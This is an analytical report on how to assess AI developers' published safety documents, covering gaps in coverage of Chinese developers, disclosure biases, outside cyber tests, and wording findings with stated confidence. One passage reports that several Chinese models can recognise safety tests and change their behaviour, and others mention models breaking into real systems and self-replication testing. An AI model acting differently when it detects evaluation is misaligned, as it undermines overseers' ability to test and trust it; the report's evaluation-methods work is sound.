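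Stanford's 2026 AI Index counted 95 notable models released in 2025, 50 of them American, according to a summary by Fudan University. Blockport's *US-China AI Gap Narrows; Safety Benchmarks Lag* gives the Chinese total as 30. Chinese developers therefore produced about 32% of the notable models but only 10% of the EU summaries. The two lists cover different periods and use different criteria, so this comparison can't show how many Chinese summaries are missing, but it suggests that the inventory underrepresents Chinese developers.

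### Frameworks and release reports

Frameworks are scarcer than summaries in every country. Zhu found only twelve developers that had published a framework after the 2024 Seoul summit. Here is what some of the better-known developers outside the United States have made public.

| Developer | Published safety framework | EU summaries found |
|---|---|---|
| Naver (South Korea) | Yes | None |
| Cohere (Canada) | Yes | 1 |
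| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | Yes | None |
| Mistral (France) | No | 5 |
| DeepSeek (China) | No | 1 |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | No | None |
| Z.ai (China) | No | None |

The "no" entries come from the Future of Life Institute, which in July 2026 urged all four companies to publish a full framework. Mistral signed the European code of practice, so it may have given the AI Office a framework that the public can't see.

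Frameworks from outside the United States can be hard to compare with American ones. NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* extends the company's safety management from models to the services built on them, because the same model can pose different risks in different services. Lee (2026) gives an AI shopping agent as one of the products that prompted this change. METR notes that Cohere's framework emphasises risks in particular fields of use instead of focusing only on catastrophic risk.

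There is no public sign that any Chinese developer has published a framework or a release report under California's SB 53. Some developers outside the United States publish similar information voluntarily. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a technical paper from the Swiss team that built the Apertus model, describes the team's safety tests. The team tested every release candidate by hand and could block any that failed. It also gave outside evaluators versions of the model with the refusals removed, because anyone who downloads an open model can remove them. The team kept the criteria for the manual tests private because they could help people cause harm.

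### Why the coverage is uneven

Each law applies to companies that offer models in a particular place. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* points out that many of the companies SB 53 covers are based in California, where a regulator can easily reach them. A Chinese company that serves mainly Chinese customers may have no obligations under the California or EU laws.

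Thresholds exclude other developers, and outsiders often can't tell which. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations for each parameter the model uses, multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. If Kimi K3 used all its parameters for every token, training on about 6 trillion tokens would have taken it past California's threshold of 10^26 operations. If it used only 5% of them for each token, as some large models do, it would have needed about 119 trillion tokens. So the published size alone isn't enough to tell whether SB 53 covers the model. Revenue also matters. Alibaba and Tencent would easily qualify as large developers if they trained a frontier model, but a start-up might not.

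A developer can post a model with open weights on a download site, and Europeans can run it even if the developer has no office, staff or paying customers in Europe. The EU still requires a summary if the developer has placed the model on the European market, but a company with nothing in Europe is harder to fine than one that sells subscriptions there.

An assessor who searches only in English for the title of a European form will also miss safety information on a Chinese company's website. Chinese law requires developers to file safety assessments of many public AI services with the country's internet regulator. The regulator doesn't publish them, so a company may have done a good deal of paperwork that no outsider can read.

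### Reading disclosure as danger

Companies that look for failures and publish them build up longer records of failure, so an assessor who measures risk by the length of the record will rate the most open companies as the most dangerous.

Take a simple count of models breaking into real systems. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents in 2026 after searching hundreds of millions of transcripts. Suppose another developer has disclosed none. The number on the public record is:

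incidents on record = incidents that happened × share the company found × share it published

If Anthropic found and published all of its incidents, its true number is four. If the other developer had 20 incidents, found five and published none, its public count would be zero. The assessor would rank the other developer as safer even though it had five times as many incidents. The other developer's figures are invented, but a public count could not rule them out.

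The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Differences in incident counts between countries would therefore also partly reflect which countries have such arrangements.

Grades can mislead in the same way. DeepSeek published a summary and received a D+ for both transparency and usefulness. Moonshot has no summary in the inventory, so it has no grade. In a table of grades, DeepSeek would look worse than a company that had disclosed less.

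### Reading silence as a lack of safety work

The opposite mistake is to assume that a company has done only what it has published. For example, DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive hacking without publishing the results, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). An assessor who saw only the F that the Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek for risk assessment might conclude that it doesn't test for dangerous abilities. The institute acknowledges that it's difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice.

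An assessor can therefore write that DeepSeek reportedly ran these tests but hasn't published the findings. The assessor no longer has grounds to say that the company did nothing, but a report of unpublished tests isn't evidence that the models passed them, so it shouldn't improve the assessor's view of the models much.

Among Chinese companies, Z.ai answered the institute's 2026 survey, while Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not. Two Western companies, xAI and Mistral, also did not answer.

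### What studies of Chinese developers have found

The Future of Life Institute's experts found no published framework at any of the three Chinese companies in the index, and they attributed the ratings of all three largely to Chinese regulation. They considered Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers, and Alibaba Cloud more open than its peers about its models' tendency towards misalignment. To reduce bias, the institute had given the experts a short guide to how Chinese rules affect what companies do and disclose.

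In the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai was sharing more about how it assessed risk. The reviewers also praised some practices that Chinese law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. Someone who looked only for a California-style framework would have missed these practices.

Chinese developers were absent from the early searches, but they have published eight training data summaries, seven of which the AI Accountability Lab has graded. MiniMax and Tencent each received a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness, slightly above Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades for usefulness. ByteDance's four summaries scored about the same as Anthropic's, though one was a little lower on usefulness. These grades cover only companies that chose or felt obliged to publish, so they can't represent Chinese developers in general.

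Chinese companies have also made commitments that don't appear in European or American collections. Seventeen of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. That month the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, intended as an example for other developers. The framework is useful background, but an assessor shouldn't attribute its contents to a company that hasn't adopted it.

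The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* (2026) reports that Chinese industry insiders say their companies manage risk in their own way and that outsiders shouldn't judge them "through a Western lens". This is a reasonable objection to marking a company down for lacking a document that its government doesn't require. It's less convincing when the question is whether a model would help someone attack a computer network, because the answer doesn't depend on where the developer is based.

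Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around a Shanghai conference, found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own. Chinese regulators concentrate on information security and on what AI systems are allowed to say. If both observations are right, the confidential filings may contain little about catastrophic risk. Several people at the conference argued that American restrictions on computing power leave Chinese laboratories with less of it for testing. They have an interest in ending those restrictions, so the claim needs independent support.

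### Correcting for the skew

The first correction is to state which population the evidence covers. The World Internet Conference does this well by warning readers not to treat its sample of 24 countries as a ranking or draw conclusions about countries outside it. A statement about EU summaries should likewise give the number of developers, their home countries and the date of the count.

Results should also be broken down by country where there are enough of them, because an average across all 64 graded summaries would mostly describe American companies. There are only four Chinese developers, so it makes more sense to list their results individually than to average them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting a model's behaviour separately from its documentation and from the access that testers had. It also warns against concluding from a model's open or closed status that its developer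 invests less in safety. Separate columns for behaviour, documentation and access would prevent a missing document from lowering a model's score for behaviour.

Direct testing can fill many of the gaps, and open weights make it possible without the developer's help. In July 2026, the British and American governments' testing bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

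| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits that gained full control of the target program | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. The testers had turned off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the table compares the models' abilities rather than the products ordinary users get. Even so, an assessor learns more about Kimi K3's hacking ability from this test than from the absence of a release report.

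Direct tests also have weaknesses. Neo Research, a Singapore-based laboratory, found that several Chinese models can recognise safety tests and change their behaviour, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on this measure. A reassuring result on a behavioural test is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. Testing also can't show what a developer did before release or how it uses its models internally.

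Chinese-language sources can help with some of this. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, regularly tests Chinese models. *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's newsletter, reported that most of the coding models CAICT tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking. But CAICT often doesn't name the models. *ChinAI*, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, quotes its finding that harmful outputs from "a domestic reasoning large model" rose by 200% under attack. An assessor can use this as evidence about Chinese models as a group, but not about a particular developer. *AI Safety in China* also lists regular updates from Concordia AI's own platform for monitoring frontier risks, which it describes as independent evaluation.

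Voluntary disclosures also belong in the record. In August 2026, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company published the model's scores on two hacking tests and had vetted security partners examine the model during the delay. An assessor could code those scores the same way as results from an American release report, noting that no law required their publication.

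### Whether the gaps matter at the frontier

One response is that the most capable models are mostly American, so the documents cover the frontier better than they cover the world. The evidence largely supports this. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* found that the models best at hacking in its tests had consistently been closed. Two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For someone asking what the strongest models can do, detailed reports from Anthropic and OpenAI are more useful than summaries from a dozen developers of weaker models.

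But the advantage has shrunk. The institute measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. According to Fudan University's summary of the AI Index, the leading American model was only 2.7% ahead of the leading Chinese one in March 2026 on Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences. In July Kimi K3 briefly overtook Claude Fable 5 on a leaderboard for one kind of coding. Coverage of the leading American models is also incomplete. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November, were on neither of the AI Accountability Lab's lists on 2 December.

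A model's rank also matters less for misuse than for other questions. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can remove its safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor them, and the developer can't withdraw it. An open model several months behind the frontier could therefore help an attacker more than a stronger closed one. According to Chan's *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, Chinese companies overwhelmingly dominate open models. An assessor studying what anyone can download and run should start with direct tests of those models, because their developers publish the fewest mandated documents.

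## Writing a finding that rests on these documents

An assessor who has read and checked every document can still word a finding incorrectly. "The company says it will test its models" can easily become "the company tests its models", which is a different claim and needs different evidence. The two main international assessments of 2026 are mostly careful with developers' documents, but each contains sentences that obscure their sources or go beyond what those sources support.

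### What the International AI Safety Report cites

The February 2026 edition of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has 1,451 references, according to BISI's publication of the same title (2026). An asterisk marks each reference that a for-profit AI company published or that has mostly company authors. Of the first 27 references, 22 have an asterisk. Six are system cards or model cards, for models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none is a safety framework or a training-data summary. These proportions won't hold for the whole list, because the opening references mostly give examples of AI models.

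A later table compares the frameworks of 12 developers but gives version numbers for only four. One is Anthropic's version 2.2, which the company replaced the same month.

The report came too early to make much use of mandated documents. When it was published, SB 53 had been in force for about a month, and researchers searching in January had found no EU summaries from the largest developers. Bengio and colleagues write that it is "too early to assess in detail" how the new laws will affect companies' practices. The January 2025 edition had two updates, according to the Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025), but no update to the 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December.

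Bengio and colleagues write carefully about both frameworks and risk ratings. They describe frameworks as plans, note that there are "no standardised external audits" of whether companies follow them, and cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They write that OpenAI "treats" GPT-5-Thinking as having High capability in biology and chemistry, and that it did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence.

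They are less careful about one experiment. They write that in a "recently published real-world uplift study", AI systems without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. (An uplift study compares people who have the AI system with people who have only other resources, such as the internet.) The sentence doesn't say that the study comes from Anthropic's own 2025 publication on Claude Opus 4, so the asterisk is the only warning that a developer reported the result. Asterisks are easy to miss, and the report doesn't apply them consistently. The paper on AlphaFold 3 has none, although Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs produced it.

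The source can be even harder to see in a chart. One graph in the report shows leading models approaching or passing expert performance on tests related to biological and chemical weapons, and all four of the graph's references are company documents.

### What the UN panel cites

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July with 386 references. Four are frameworks or framework announcements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all dating from 2024 or 2025, when publishing them was voluntary. The list has no system cards or training-data summaries, and the text mentions "some legally mandated disclosures" only in passing.

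The panel uses the four frameworks to support the statement that leading developers "have begun restricting deployment of models that exceed internally defined risk thresholds". A framework can show that a company has set a threshold and plans to act on it, but not that the company has restricted a model. Anthropic's April 2026 announcements about Claude Mythos Preview, which the panel cites in its next sentence, are better evidence because the company did restrict that model to selected organisations.

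In its next sentence, the panel usefully qualifies this by saying that developers define the thresholds themselves, "without standardized evaluation or external verification". It also warns that government experts mostly receive the test data that companies choose to share. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026), and by then there will be many more release reports to cite.

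### Matching the claim to the evidence

The main rule is that a framework supports a finding worded "the developer says it will", a release report supports "the developer reports that", and only a checked result supports "the model can".

| Evidence | Sentence it supports | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI says it will hold back a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. | High that OpenAI made the promise; none stated on whether it will keep it |
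| OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI reports that Astra broke into a widely used browser without expert guidance. | High that OpenAI reported it; medium that an outsider would get the same result |
| The UK AI Security Institute's own report | Claude Mythos Preview can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. | High, for the version tested and a network without active defenders |

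The last column shows why an assessor has to specify which claim a confidence label covers. "OpenAI reports that Astra broke into a browser (high confidence)" could mean that the assessor is highly confident that OpenAI reported this or that Astra did it. Putting the label directly after the claim it covers, or writing two sentences, avoids the ambiguity.

The rule also applies to failures. If an outside tester concludes that a model can't complete a task, the finding should be that it "did not complete the task in this test", because a different version of the model, or a tester who tries harder, may get a different result.

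A checked result supports only what the test measured. Bengio and colleagues cite outside research in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. An assessor can write with high confidence that o3 beat most experts on that test. It is much less certain whether o3 would help someone make a weapon, since that person would still need equipment, restricted materials and practical skill. Several earlier uplift studies found little or no effect, but they were small and used older models.

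### What the IPCC's scale adds

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has the best-known system for stating confidence in a scientific assessment. Under its 2010 guidance, authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They combine the two into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. On a separate scale for probability, "likely" means a chance of at least 66%. Authors generally use that scale only when they have enough evidence to estimate a probability.

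Rating evidence and agreement separately would help AI assessors too. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI each judged that its September model did not reach its higher thresholds for biological risk. Agreement is high, but the evidence is limited because each company judged its own model by its own threshold. An assessor could defend medium confidence at most, and a single combined rating would not show that the limited evidence is the reason.

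The IPCC's idea of agreement needs adjusting for AI, though. Climate scientists at many institutions can measure the same atmosphere, but most of the evidence about an unreleased AI model comes from one company or from testers it admitted, so five documents that agree may amount to one source. The probability scale is also hard to use, because there are seldom enough independent tests to justify a figure such as 66%. The IPCC's full assessments come out years apart, while OpenAI's system cards for leading models came out weeks apart in 2026, so a finding about AI needs a date in the sentence that states it.

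One workable scale would be:

- **High:** a checked result directly supports the claim, and nothing credible contradicts it.
- **Medium:** detailed self-reported results support it, with an outside check on part of it.
- **Low:** the only support is a plan, or a self-reported result with little detail.

### A finding from start to end

Suppose an assessor drafts the finding "Frontier developers test for help with biological weapons before release." The assessor needs to check which developers test, what they test, and when.

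| Developers | What they say they will do | What they report having done | Outside check | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Assess models against two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical risk | The same four biology tests in five successive system cards from February to September 2026 | The nonprofit SecureBio published its own report on testing GPT-5.6 Sol before release | Detailed attack scenarios; how many virology questions Astra refused |
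| Anthropic | Apply stronger safeguards above set thresholds | Expert reviews, a planning exercise and automated tests for Mythos 5.1 | Outside experts took part, by Anthropic's account | Which version produced some of the scores |
| Google DeepMind | Watch for "critical capability levels" in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk | An early warning for chemical and biological risk from Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in 2025 | Not yet searched | A 2026 release report, not yet searched for |
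| Amazon, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI | Manage biological or CBRN risk | Not yet searched | Not yet searched | Release reports |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai | No published framework found | No release report found | None found | Any public account of such tests |

In the second column, biological threats appear in 11 of the 12 frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compare, all except Cohere's. But a company can name a risk without promising to test for it before every release, and even if it does promise, the rule allows only "say they will". Only OpenAI and Anthropic have 2026 results in the table, so the assessor has to write "OpenAI and Anthropic" instead of "Frontier developers" until they have searched for the other companies' reports.

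"Help with biological weapons" is also too strong, and "abilities relevant to biological weapons" is more accurate. Bengio and colleagues explain that a realistic test of weapons assistance could break national security law or an international treaty, so researchers often measure help with harmless tasks that need similar skills. The companies' exams and exercises are substitutes of this kind.

The evidence supports "before release" fairly well. The virology test used a pre-release version of Astra. SecureBio's report is the best evidence on timing because OpenAI didn't write it, though SecureBio needed OpenAI's permission to test the model. OpenAI's five cards show that it regularly reports such tests, but they aren't five independent confirmations.

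The assessor then has to allow for countries the documents don't cover. No Chinese company in the table has published a framework. The World Internet Conference lists a second version of the risk framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, dated July 2026, but that framework is a template for other developers and isn't evidence that any of them ran a test.

The final version could read:

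> As of 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic regularly test their leading models before release for abilities relevant to biological weapons (medium confidence). Public documents do not establish whether developers in China do the same.

Confidence is medium because the companies' reports are detailed, but the clearest outside check covers only one OpenAI model. A similar report from an outside tester of an Anthropic model would be a good reason to raise the confidence level. If either company released a new leading model without reporting any biological tests, the assessor would have to reconsider the word "regularly" in the finding.

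The finding also doesn't cover how well the tests measure the danger. A claim about that would need a separate sentence with lower confidence, because the UN panel can't yet draw confident conclusions about how much AI actually contributes to biological risk.

### Common mistakes

| Mistake | How it shows in a text | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Citing a version without identifying it | "Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2025) requires..." | "Version 2.2, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, required..." |
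| Treating a missing report as a negative result | "Moonshot does not test its models for biological risk." | "A search on 2 December found no release report from Moonshot." |
| Averaging scores that aren't comparable | "Leading models average 58% on a virology test." | "Anthropic reports 0.58 and OpenAI 57.8%, under different conditions." |
| Counting repeats as separate evidence | "Several sources confirm that the safeguards work." | "OpenAI reports that the safeguards work; the other sources repeat its statement." |
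| Dropping the developer's name | "A recent study found..." | "Anthropic reports that its own study found..." |

The UN panel's reference list has two examples of the first mistake. It cites Anthropic's policy with the year 2025 and a link to a page that Anthropic updates, so a reader who followed the link in July 2026 would have found version 3 or later. It also cites Google DeepMind's framework only by the year 2025, but Google DeepMind published both version 2.0 and version 3.0 that year, with different thresholds for AI research. The World Internet Conference cites some of its web sources better, giving both the publication date and the access date.

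Counting the same evidence more than once is the hardest mistake to spot, because each citation can be correct. In the chapter on biological and chemical risks, Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic's publication on Claude Opus 4 at least eight times. The citations support different statements, so the repetition is legitimate, but a reader who counted them would greatly overestimate the number of sources. The UN panel lists the *International AI Safety Report 2026* twice, as references 10 and 21, with different web addresses. Bengio chairs that report and co-chairs the panel, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups.

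To avoid double counting, an assessor can add a column to the evidence table that names who first produced each result. A system card, a news story about it and an international report that cites it would then have the same entry in that column, and the assessor would count them once.
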